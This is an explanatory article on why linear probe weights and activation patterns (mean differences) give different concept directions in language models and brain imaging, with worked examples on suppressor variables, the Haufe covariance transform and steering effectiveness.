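# Decoder weights and activation patterns as estimates of concept directions

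## What are probe weights, activation patterns and steering vectors?

Decoder weights and activation patterns are two estimates of a concept direction, which is a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as truth or positive sentiment, inside a neural network. Researchers use concept directions to detect a concept while a network runs, and to strengthen or remove it. The decoder weights come from a simple formula that uses the network's internal numbers to predict whether the concept is present. The activation pattern is the change in those numbers when the concept appears. The two estimates usually point in different directions, and the choice between them can determine whether an intervention on a language model works. Both are also used in brain imaging, where sensor readings take the place of the network's internal numbers.

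### Activations and concept directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and after every layer the model holds a list of numbers for that token, called the activation, x. In a mid-sized model, x has several thousand entries, or coordinates, so one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, or as an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point. Much of the work on concept directions takes x from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, for instance, take it at the last token of a text, by which point the model has processed all the earlier tokens.

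Early interpretability work often looked for single coordinates that tracked a concept. A concept may instead correspond to a direction, which is a fixed combination of many coordinates. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call such a concept linearly represented. To study truth, they collected activations for plain statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and plotted them along the two axes on which the activations varied most. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the true statements separated visibly from the false ones. But for one set of statements and their negations, the axis separating true from false statements was, at some layers, nearly at right angles to the axis separating true from false negations, so the idea that a concept has one direction is a hypothesis to check in each case.

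Researchers use a concept direction in three ways. In probing, they compute a number from the activation x that indicates whether the concept is present. In steering, they add a vector to x while the model runs, so the later layers work from the altered activation and the model's behaviour changes. In concept erasure, they edit x until no linear decoder can predict the concept better than a constant guess.

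### A worked example in two coordinates

Two coordinates are enough to define everything else. Suppose a model had these (invented) activations for four statements:

| Statement | Label | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Toronto is in Canada | true | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | 3 | 3 | 0 |

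The **mean difference**, δ, is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (2, 2), so δ = (2, 0). Going from false to true raises x₁ by 2 on average and doesn't change the average of x₂. The activation pattern, a, gives the sign and strength of each coordinate's change with the concept. For a label with only two values, the pattern is the mean difference.

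**Covariance** measures whether two coordinates vary together. To calculate it, we subtract each coordinate's average from its value in each example, multiply the two differences, and average the products. In the two true statements, x₁ is 3 and then 5, with an average of 4, while x₂ is 1 and then 3, with an average of 2. Both coordinates are 1 below average in the first statement and 1 above in the second, so the products are (−1)(−1) = 1 and (1)(1) = 1, and the covariance is 1. It is also 1 for the false statements. A positive covariance means that the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The covariance of a coordinate with itself is its variance, and a covariance matrix is a square table of the covariances for every pair of coordinates.

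The covariance depends on which average we measure from. Distances from each class's own average give the within-class covariance, Σ_W, which captures how activations vary among statements with the same label. In real text, this variation comes from things like topic and phrasing, and it is noise when the goal is to find truth. Distances from the average of all four statements give the total covariance, Σ, which also includes the gap between the classes. Here that gap raises the variance of x₁ from 1 to 2 and leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged.

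A **probe** is a linear decoder that a researcher trains to predict the label. It has one weight per coordinate, and together the weights form a vector w, the filter. Its score for an activation is the dot product w·x: multiply each coordinate by its weight and add up the results. The usual training method is **logistic regression**, which turns the score into a probability by adding a constant b and squashing the total into the range from 0 to 1:

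p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible, normally with a penalty on large weights. In the example, w = (4, −4) and b = −4 give each true statement a total of 4 and each false one a total of −4, which correspond to probabilities of about 98 and 2 per cent. Larger weights would fit the labels better, so without the penalty they would keep growing. As the penalty weakens, the direction of w approaches that of (1, −1).

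The −1 weight on x₂ cancels the variation that x₂ shares with x₁, even though x₂ has the same average in both classes. The mean difference doesn't correct for this shared variation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the mean difference uses only the two class averages, whereas logistic regression fits its weights on all the training examples solely to tell the classes apart.

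The usual measure of a probe's performance is its **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The weights (1, −1) put all four true–false pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 1. With δ as the weights, only x₁ counts, so Tokyo and Chicago tie and the AUROC is 3.5/4, or about 0.88. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off between "present" and "absent". Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer it to accuracy for that reason, since a cut-off that suits a logistic-regression score does not suit a mean-difference score, and one that suits the training data may not suit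 new data.

### Scores and displacements

A probe turns an activation into a number. A steering vector is a displacement that can be added to an activation to give another activation.

Probe weights are like a shop's price list, while activations and differences between activations are like a customer's basket. The price list and the basket each have one number per product, and multiplying each price by its quantity and adding up the results gives the bill. Adding the price list to the basket would make no sense, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length.

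Changing the units affects the mean difference and the probe's weights in opposite ways. Recording x₁ in units half the size doubles its values, so the mean difference becomes (4, 0), but the probe's weight on x₁ must halve to keep the scores the same. Sadeghi and Becker faced a larger version of this problem when they transferred directions from one language model to another. They fitted linear maps between the two models' activations, one each way. To transfer a steering vector from model A to model B, they applied the map from A to B, but for a probe they needed the transpose (rows and columns exchanged) of the map from B to A.

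Within a single model, the difference between w and δ can go unnoticed, because the two vectors have the same number of entries and the software will add either one to x. One argument for adding w is that the probe's score rises fastest in that direction. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inference-Time Intervention* that moving x along the probe weights amounts to one gradient step towards a higher predicted probability of truth.

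But this prediction comes from the probe, which the model's later layers don't use. Adding δ = (2, 0) to the activation for the false statement about Hanoi moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 1), exactly where a true statement sits. Adding (1, −1) raises the probe's score by the same 2 points with a shorter vector, but it moves the activation to (2, 0), which resembles none of the four statements' activations. The model might then treat the statement as true, but that depends on what its later layers compute from (2, 0), and the probe wasn't trained to predict that.

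In the same picture, erasure means setting x₁ to zero. This puts both the true and the false statements at (0, 1) and (0, 3), so a decoder cannot tell them apart. Removing one direction is seldom enough in real activations, and methods differ in what they remove. According to Sadeghi and Becker, some remove several directions, while others compute in closed form the whole subspace that linear classifiers use.

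Researchers compare two directions using **cosine similarity**, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. For (1, −1) and (2, 0), it is 2/(1.41 × 2), or about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance even though the angle is still over 70 degrees. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports similar values for 150 logistic-regression probes trained on two language models. Each probe was trained to predict whether transplanting an activation from a written-out chain of reasoning into a run where the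 model answers immediately would produce the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the corresponding activation pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The median cosine between the mean difference and the pattern was 0.99 in both.

### Good detectors that steer weakly

Adding a probe's weights to a model's activations often changes the model's behaviour only slightly, even when the probe detects a concept almost without error. This suggests the weights may not point along whatever the model uses to represent that concept. Sadeghi and Becker tested the effect in three language models, comparing directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. Their best probes, computed directly from the class averages and the covariance rather than by logistic regression, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 for truthfulness and sentiment. The mean difference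 reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Yet on truthfulness the best probes shifted the models' preference for true answers 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did. On sentiment the two had about the same effect.

Earlier work with trained probes had shown the same thing. Li and colleagues steered a LLaMA model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored the answers for being both true and informative. The score was 30.5 per cent without steering, 34.8 with probe weights and 42.3 with the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark also found that the mean difference usually shifted a model's true-or-false answers more than logistic-regression weights did, although the two were about equally accurate at classifying statements, so a difference in detection cannot fully explain the difference in steering.

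The mean difference is not always better at steering. For deception and high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio found the usual result that logistic regression detects better and the mean difference steers better. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), they found the reverse, which they suspect was partly due to the layout of their training texts.

Brain-imaging researchers had encountered the same confusion between reading and encoding about a decade earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned that a sensor can have a large decoder weight without picking up the brain process in question, so a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

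## Why does a good decoder give weight to channels that carry no signal?

A decoder's weight on a channel depends on what the other channels contain, so a channel that carries no signal can get a large weight because it helps remove noise from a channel that does. Haufe and colleagues worked this out for two kinds of brain recording. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Each electrode or voxel is a channel, and the readings from all channels at one moment make up the activation x.

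A surgeon who uses brain recordings to decide which tissue to remove must know where a brain function lies. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient only has to get the patient's intention right, no matter which electrodes contribute. Decoder weights suit the interface, but they can mislead the surgeon because they can be large where the signal is absent and small where it is present.

### Forward and backward models

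A forward model describes how the measurements arise. In its linear form it is

x = As + ε

where s is a list of hidden signals (the brain's response to a picture, say), ε is noise, and A is a table with one row per channel and one column per signal. Each column is the activation pattern of one signal. For EEG this is close to the literal physics: the current from a brain source spreads through the head and reaches many electrodes at once, and the contributions of different sources add up. With a single signal, A shrinks to one column, the pattern a.

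A backward model goes from the measurements to an estimate of the signals:

ŝ = Wᵀx

Each column of W is a filter, and its dot product with x gives one estimated signal. A probe is a backward model with one column, w.

The pattern a multiplies the signal to give the channels' readings, while the weights w multiply the readings to give the signal, so a and w need not be alike. A channel that the signal doesn't reach has a zero entry in a but can still have a nonzero entry in w.

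Which model counts as forward depends on what the researcher controls. In most imaging experiments the researcher chooses the stimulus and measures the brain, so the forward model runs from stimulus to brain. In optogenetics, researchers switch neurons on and off with light and measure behaviour, so the forward model has to describe the behaviour, as Haufe and colleagues point out. Steering a language model looks more like optogenetics, since the researcher sets the activation and observes what the model does.

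### Subtracting a distractor

Suppose channel 1 picks up the signal s together with a strong distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up only the distractor:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, although x₂ contains no signal and the pattern is (1, 0). The four invented statements in the previous section followed the same rule, with s equal to 2 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. Non-zero weights on two channels imply only that at least one of them contains the signal.

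The channels can also be time intervals. A decoder that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity just before the stimulus from the activity just after it. The earlier interval then gets a large weight, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, used this case to show how little the filter's direction can depend on the signal. The filter's dot product must be 1 with the signal's pattern and 0 with the distractor's pattern. With two channels, the second condition alone fixes the direction. If the distractor's pattern changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the filter turns from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5). If the distractor's pattern stays at (1, 1) and the signal's pattern changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), the filter becomes (2, −2), which is longer but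 points the same way. The filter's direction alone is therefore not enough to work out which channels the signal reaches.

In the same paper, Kindermans and colleagues tested whether this matters in VGG16, a deep network that classifies images. For each neuron, they compared how much information the weight vector and a direction estimated from the data captured about the neuron's output. The estimated direction captured more. They concluded that the network operates largely in conditions where the weights have distractors to cancel.

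### Two Gaussian channels

Real noise seldom cancels exactly. Haufe and colleagues therefore also give an example in which both channels are noisy and the noise is only partly shared. The two classes could be two imagined movements, one of the left hand and one of the right. Their averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the mean difference is δ = (3, 0) and channel 2 has no information about the class. Within each class the readings follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the covariance matrix

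Σ_W = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the linear decoder that makes the fewest errors is the linear discriminant (LDA), whose weights are w = Σ_W⁻¹δ. To invert a two-by-two matrix, we swap the diagonal entries, flip the signs of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant:

determinant = 1.02 × 0.15 − (−0.30)² = 0.063

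Σ_W⁻¹ = (1/0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02]

w = Σ_W⁻¹ (3, 0) = (3/0.063) × (0.15, 0.30) ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

The weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the channel that has all of it. Haufe and colleagues report the correlations below for their simulated sample; the other columns follow from the matrix.

| Score | Gap between class averages | Variance within a class | Correlation with label | Errors with a cut-off at 0 |
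|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 7% |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 50% |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 3 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1% |

Adding 2x₂ leaves the gap between the classes at 3 but removes more than half of the variance. The factor of 2 comes from the noise alone. Within a class, the covariance of the two channels divided by the variance of x₂ is −0.30/0.15 = −2, so when x₂ is 0.1 above its average, x₁ is on average 0.2 below its own. Adding 2x₂ corrects for that. The noise also determines the sign of the weight on x₂, regardless of the label. The weight is positive here because the noise in the two channels moves in opposite directions, and it was negative in the heartbeat case because the noise moved together.

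Haufe and colleagues say a filter must both amplify the signal and suppress everything else. A filter that points along the pattern amplifies the signal best, but suppressing the strongest noise requires a filter nearly perpendicular to it, so that this noise adds little to the score. In the example, the noise varies most along the direction (1, −0.31), which is only 17 degrees from the pattern. The filter (1, 2) is 81 degrees from that noise and 63 degrees from the pattern. A fully perpendicular filter, about (1, 3.2), would be worse because its larger weight on x₂ lets in more of the remaining noise, and the variance within a class goes back up to 0.64.

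A decoder can also give zero or negative weight to a channel that carries signal. Suppose the signal is half as strong in channel 2 as in channel 1, so the pattern is (2, 1), and the noise in each channel has variance 1. If the noise in the two channels has a correlation of 0.5, the LDA weight on channel 2 is exactly zero. If the correlation is 0.8, the weights are proportional to (2, −1). The weight on channel 2 is then negative even though the signal there is positive, because the channel is more useful for measuring the noise than for detecting the signal.

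In an independent review, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) reached the same conclusion and described another way an informative channel can get no weight. When two voxels hold the same signal, a decoder with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights may arbitrarily pick one and ignore the other. Such penalties leave fewer weights to explain, but they don't necessarily make a decoder easier to interpret, because the number of non-zero weights can differ from the number of channels that carry the signal. A filter with few non-zero weights can extract a signal present in many channels, and the heartbeat decoder needs both of its weights to extract a signal present in only one.

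Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest interpreting only a decoder's accuracy. Training a separate decoder on each small region of the brain and mapping their accuracy shows where information is present without relying on any single weight. Haufe and colleagues instead keep the original decoder and multiply its weights by the data covariance. This has become a routine step in brain imaging. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a study of magnetic recordings, applies it because a decoder can give weight to sources that only help to cancel noise.

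### Suppressors

A channel like x₂ is a suppressor, which means that it is unrelated to the concept but a decoder uses it to cancel noise in other channels. The idea goes back at least to 1941, and Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that the definitions since then partly contradict one another. Their own definition is broader than the one here because it allows a suppressor to contain some information about the label.

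They illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simplified formula, blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. Apart from the noise, a reading of 129 fits a diabetic patient with C = 10 and also a healthy patient with C = 110. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so C alone predicts nothing. But among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast already explains the reading. A good decoder gives C a negative weight, and anyone who took that weight for an effect would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

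Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Two independent causes become associated when we hold their common effect fixed, and the decoder uses that association. Martin and Haufe propose an importance score that replaces "given that we observe this glucose value" with "if we set glucose to this value". This breaks the association and gives breakfast an importance of zero. Their score requires a diagram of what causes what, and nobody has one for the thousands of coordinates in a language model's activations.

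### Do feature-attribution methods make the same mistake?

Feature-attribution methods score how important each input is to a model's output, and people use them to explain models far more complex than a linear decoder. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed the common methods on a general version of the two-channel example. If the noise in the channels has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂). The suppressor's weight therefore grows without limit relative to the other channel's as s₂ shrinks. They counted a feature as important only if it was statistically associated with the label, so x₂ should score zero.

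| Method | What it computes | Score of the suppressor when c ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with each feature (for a linear decoder, the weights) | Not zero |
| LIME | The weights of a simple linear model that imitates the original near one example | Not zero |
| SHAP | A feature's average contribution when it joins different sets of other features | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | The sum of the gradients along a path from a baseline input | Not zero |
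| Permutation importance | The rise in error after shuffling one feature across examples | Not zero |
| Counterfactuals | The smallest change to the input that flips the decision | Includes a change to x₂ |
| Activation pattern | The covariance of each feature with the decoder's score | Zero |
| FIRM | How much the average score varies with the value of one feature | Zero |

The two methods that pass account for how the features vary together in the training data. Most of the others use only the model, or change one feature as if the rest would stay the same.

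Permutation importance correctly identifies x₂ as an input the decoder needs. Without x₂, the variance within a class in the Gaussian example rises from 0.42 back to 1.02. The score is therefore useful to an engineer deciding which sensors to keep, but it is misleading for the surgeon, who wants to know which inputs are related to the brain function.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that explainable AI research rarely specifies which question a method should answer. For example, a hiring model may have a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex because it is discriminating, or because it is removing the influence of sex from some other input. The weight looks the same in both cases. In the heartbeat case, the decoder's score is exactly s, so it is statistically independent of x₂ despite the weight of −1, and it is hard to say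 in what sense the decoder "bases its decision" on x₂. Researchers usually check an attribution method by deleting the features it ranks highly and seeing whether accuracy drops, but this cannot settle the question because deleting a suppressor also lowers accuracy. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem formally first, then design a method for it and test that method on data where the right answer is known.

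Martin and Haufe acknowledge that requiring each feature to be associated with the label on its own can exclude features that are informative only in combination. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Together the features determine the label, but neither predicts it alone, so testing them one at a time would rule out both. A linear decoder couldn't use these two features either, so the objection matters mainly for explanations of non-linear models.

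In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of test the 2026 paper calls for. They generated images of 8 by 8 pixels with a signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners, a distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners, and correlated noise everywhere. They trained logistic-regression classifiers on 100 such datasets and tested whether each attribution method could identify the signal pixels. Even when the classifiers were nearly perfect, LIME and permutation importance reached an AUROC of only about 0.6, close to guessing, while the activation pattern came close to 1. Some methods gave more importance to the upper-right corner, which had no signal, than to the lower-left corner, which had signal and no distractor.

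False alarms have causes other than suppressors. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that attributions also depend on how conspicuous a feature is, whether or not it is informative.

### How often does this happen in real data?

In all the examples so far, the designers chose the noise. Wilming and colleagues concede that the effect of suppressors in practice "is hard to estimate" and may differ a great deal between fields. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) suspected that the published examples were unusually unfavourable because their signals were weak, and tested this with real noise.

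The researchers started with an electrocorticography (ECoG) recording, made with electrodes inside the skull, of one epilepsy patient who rested for five minutes with eyes closed. After they discarded bad electrodes, 38 channels remained. They cut the recording into short trials and randomly assigned each to an imaginary condition, A or B. After cleaning, they had 60 A trials and 56 B trials. Because the patient had done nothing different in the two conditions, the researchers could add an artificial signal to the A trials and know exactly which channels contained it. They varied the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the noise level and the number of channels that received it from 2 to all 38.

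They trained two decoders on each version. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Multiple kernel learning (MKL) weights whole channels as groups and favours solutions that use few of them. When the signal was weak, both decoders gave weight to some channels that carried no signal, though MKL did so less often than the SVM. With strong signals these false positives disappeared, and in most settings a signal-free channel was unlikely to rank among the ten with the largest weights. The average cosine between the SVM's weights and the true signal was 0.66 across individual time points and 0.84 after averaging within channels. For MKL, the averages were 0.58 and 0.72. The channel-by-channel statistical test that researchers often treat as the ground truth produced false positives when the signal was strong.

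This is good evidence that decoders don't have to give large weights to channels without signal, but some of the figures make the decoders look better than they are. The channel averages use the absolute values of the weights, and the cosine between two lists without negative numbers can never be negative. The SVM also did best when the signal was spread over many channels, which leaves few empty channels to rank highly. But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda themselves say that in real ECoG recordings, only about 2 to 20 per cent of channels typically respond selectively to human faces.

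A strong signal does not stop every decoder from giving weight to channels that carry no signal. In the Gaussian example, moving the class averages further apart lengthens δ but leaves the LDA weights proportional to (1, 2). A stronger signal probably helped in the ECoG study because the SVM penalises large weights and had 38,038 features for only 116 trials, so it could separate widely spaced classes without cancelling much noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda accept that it is not straightforward to tell which of their settings a real dataset resembles. They also used one patient's noise throughout and did not vary its correlation between channels, which determines a suppressor's weight.

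## How does multiplying by the covariance recover the encoding pattern?

Multiplying a decoder's weights by the total covariance of the data turns a filter into a pattern. For the four invented statements about cities, the total covariance matrix is Σ = [2, 1; 1, 1] and the probe's weights point along w = (1, −1), so

Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

The weight that cancelled noise has disappeared, and the result points the same way as the mean difference, (2, 0). Haufe and colleagues proved a version of this for any linear decoder. The multiplication gives the pattern of the decoder's output, which matches the pattern of the concept only if the output tracks the concept well.

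### The theorem and its proof

A linear decoder with several outputs computes ŝ = Wᵀx, where each column of W is one filter. To keep the formulas short, assume that we have subtracted the averages, so that every variable has an average of zero. We want a forward model whose signals are the decoder's own outputs:

x = Aŝ + ε

Many matrices A would do, because the residual ε can absorb whatever Aŝ leaves out. Haufe and colleagues therefore add one condition: the residual must be uncorrelated with the outputs. Everything in x that varies linearly with the outputs then has to be in Aŝ. According to their Theorem 1, exactly one A meets this condition:

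A = Σ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Here Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. It needs an inverse, so no output may be a linear combination of the others.

The formula follows from taking the covariance of both sides of the forward model, x = Aŝ + ε, with ŝ. The left side gives Cov(x, Wᵀx) = ΣW. The right side gives AΣ_ŝ, because the residual ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. So ΣW = AΣ_ŝ, and multiplying from the right by Σ_ŝ⁻¹ gives A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹. Such a model exists for every decoder. If we define A by this formula and let ε = x − Aŝ, the covariance of ε with ŝ is ΣW − AΣ_ŝ, which is zero.

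The condition on the residual therefore defines how to split the data, so no experiment could show it to be false. Even a decoder with random weights has a pattern in this sense. Since Σ_ŝ = WᵀΣW, the formula implies that WᵀA is the identity matrix, so adding one output's pattern to x raises that output by 1 and leaves the other outputs unchanged. It also implies that Wᵀε = 0, which is stronger than the condition requires and means that the residual contributes nothing to the decoder's outputs.

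If a decoder has as many independent outputs as there are channels, W is square and invertible, and A is the inverse of Wᵀ. With fewer outputs, W has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives the wrong pattern. For a single filter, the pseudoinverse is w/(w·w), which points along w and so keeps the weights that cancel noise. Recovering the pattern requires the covariance of the data as well as the weights.

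The factor Σ_ŝ⁻¹ matters when outputs are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two signals with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and that one decoder reads x₁ while another reads x₂. Alone, the first decoder has the pattern (1, 0.5), because x₂ tends to rise when x₁ does. If we put both decoders into one W, then W is the identity matrix, Σ_ŝ equals Σ, and A = ΣΣ⁻¹ is also the identity matrix, so the first decoder's pattern becomes (1, 0). A pattern therefore depends on which other outputs are in the model, and a probe for a single concept has only one output.

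### A single output

With one output, Σ_ŝ is just the variance of the score, and the theorem becomes

a = Σw / Var(ŝ) = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one coordinate and the score, divided by the variance of the score. Computing the pattern this way takes little compute. For a model with 4,000 coordinates, it is enough to score every example and then calculate 4,000 covariances, without building Σ, which has 16 million entries.

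Least-squares regression leads to the same formula. Parra and colleagues had proposed in 2005 to look for the pattern that best reconstructs the data from the score. For coordinate i, that means choosing aᵢ to minimise the average of (xᵢ − aᵢŝ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

aᵢ = average(xᵢŝ) / average(ŝ²)

which is again the covariance divided by the variance, because the averages of xᵢ and ŝ are zero. Each entry is the slope of a line that predicts one coordinate from the score.

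This explains why suppressors get zero in the pattern. Training a probe fits all the weights together, so a coordinate can get a large weight because it corrects the errors of another. The regression for the pattern fits each coordinate separately, so a coordinate uncorrelated with the score gets a slope of zero. In the heartbeat case, the score is s, which is uncorrelated with the heartbeat d, so the slope is 1 for x₁ = s + d and 0 for x₂ = d.

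The regression form also lets researchers include what they already believe about the pattern. If a signal probably reaches only a few channels, Haufe and colleagues suggest a penalty that favours patterns with few non-zero entries. Applying the same penalty to the filter would not favour such patterns.

### Two classes and the mean difference

For a label with two values, the theorem connects the linear discriminant (LDA) to the mean difference. Let π be the share of positive examples. Each activation differs from the overall average for two reasons: it differs from the average of its own class, and that class average differs from the overall one. The first kind of variation gives Σ_W. For the second, the positive class average lies (1 − π)δ from the overall average and the negative one lies −πδ from it, so their contribution to the covariance is

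π(1 − π)²δδᵀ + (1 − π)π²δδᵀ = π(1 − π)δδᵀ

where δδᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢδⱼ. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a class average themselves average to zero within the class. This leaves

Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ

Now multiply the LDA weights, w = Σ_W⁻¹δ, by Σ. The first term returns δ. The second returns δ times a number, so

ΣΣ_W⁻¹δ = (1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ) δ

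Sadeghi and Becker state the identity in this form, with the constant written out. The number δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ is the squared distance between the class averages, measured relative to the noise. It is never negative, so the result always points along δ. The derivation uses only averages and covariances, so the classes don't have to be Gaussian. They can also have different covariances, as long as Σ_W is the average of the two weighted by class size. LDA may not be the best classifier without Gaussian classes and equal covariances, but its pattern is still the mean difference.

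The two-channel Gaussian example confirms this. Its classes are equally common and δ = (3, 0), so the gap between the classes adds 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 to the variance of x₁:

Σ = [1.02 + 2.25, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15] = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

Σ(1, 2) = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

The second channel has twice the weight of the first, but its entry in the pattern is zero. The variance of the score x₁ + 2x₂ is also 2.67, so dividing the product of the covariance and the weights by it gives a = (1, 0). The classes differ by 3 in score, and 3a equals δ.

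For a filter that isn't the LDA one, the same decomposition gives

Σw = Σ_W w + π(1 − π)(δ·w)δ

The first term describes how activations vary with the score among examples that share a label. The second is a multiple of the mean difference, δ, and grows with the gap between the classes' mean scores. If a probe gives all the training examples in a class the same score, as (1, −1) does for the four statements, then Σ_W w is zero and the pattern lies exactly along δ. A probe with more coordinates than training examples can give nearly equal scores within each class, so its pattern can lie close to δ whatever its weights look like. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed each pattern on the probe's own training examples, which may partly explain why their patterns nearly coincided with the mean differences.

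If the decoder is fitted by LDA or by ordinary least-squares regression on the label, its pattern is just the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder then adds nothing, because each channel's covariance with the label gives the same pattern. Someone who has labels and wants the concept's pattern can skip the decoder. The theorem is needed when there are no labels, or when the question is what an existing decoder responds to.

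### Multiplying a mean difference by the covariance

The mean difference can also serve as a filter, with δ·x as the score. The formula then gives Σδ, which in general does not point along δ. In the two-channel example,

Σδ = 3 × (3.27, −0.30) = (9.81, −0.90)

This vector is about 5 degrees away from δ and has a non-zero entry for the channel without information. The score here is 3x₁, which includes the noise in x₁, and x₂ shares some of that noise. If the class averages were 0.3 apart instead of 3, noise would make up more of the score and the angle would grow to 16 degrees.

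More generally, Σ multiplies a vector's component along each principal axis of the data by the variance along that axis. If δ has equal components along an axis with variance 100 and an axis with variance 1, the components of Σδ are in the ratio 100 to 1, so Σδ points almost entirely along the first axis. Σδ is still the correct pattern for the score δ·x, but δ is already the pattern of the concept, and multiplying it by Σ would distort it.

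Probes with a penalty on large weights give patterns between the mean difference δ and Σδ. Haufe and colleagues derive this for ridge regression, least-squares regression with a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights. Its filter is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix. Along an axis with variance v, the pattern therefore keeps the fraction v/(v + λ) of the mean difference. This fraction is 1 when there is no penalty. As the penalty grows, the fraction shrinks most along the axes with little variance, and the pattern's direction approaches that of Σδ.

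### The pattern of a wrong output

The formula gives the unique pattern for a decoder's output, but Haufe and colleagues warn that whether this is the pattern of a real signal depends on how well the decoder has isolated the signal. Suppose that in the heartbeat case the decoder reads only x₁, and that the heartbeat has nine times the variance of the signal. The score is then s + d, and its pattern is (1, 0.9). The second channel has a large entry even though the signal never reaches it, because the score is mostly heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues recommend measuring the decoder's accuracy on new data before deciding whether to interpret its pattern.

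Even when accuracy is high, the pattern for one brain process or concept will include channels that belong to another if the two tend to occur together. Haufe and colleagues point out that data analysis cannot determine whether such a link is natural or came from a badly designed experiment. Patterns still have an advantage over weights here, because a channel with a large entry in the pattern does vary with the output, while a channel with a large weight may be unrelated to any process of interest.

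A channel can have a large entry in the pattern even if its correlation is weak, because covariance is correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. For example, a channel with a correlation of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 50 gets a larger entry than one with a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1. In EEG, an artefact much stronger than any brain signal can therefore dominate a pattern even if it is only slightly correlated with the task. Haufe and colleagues suggest also looking at correlations when this is a risk.

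### Tests against a known pattern

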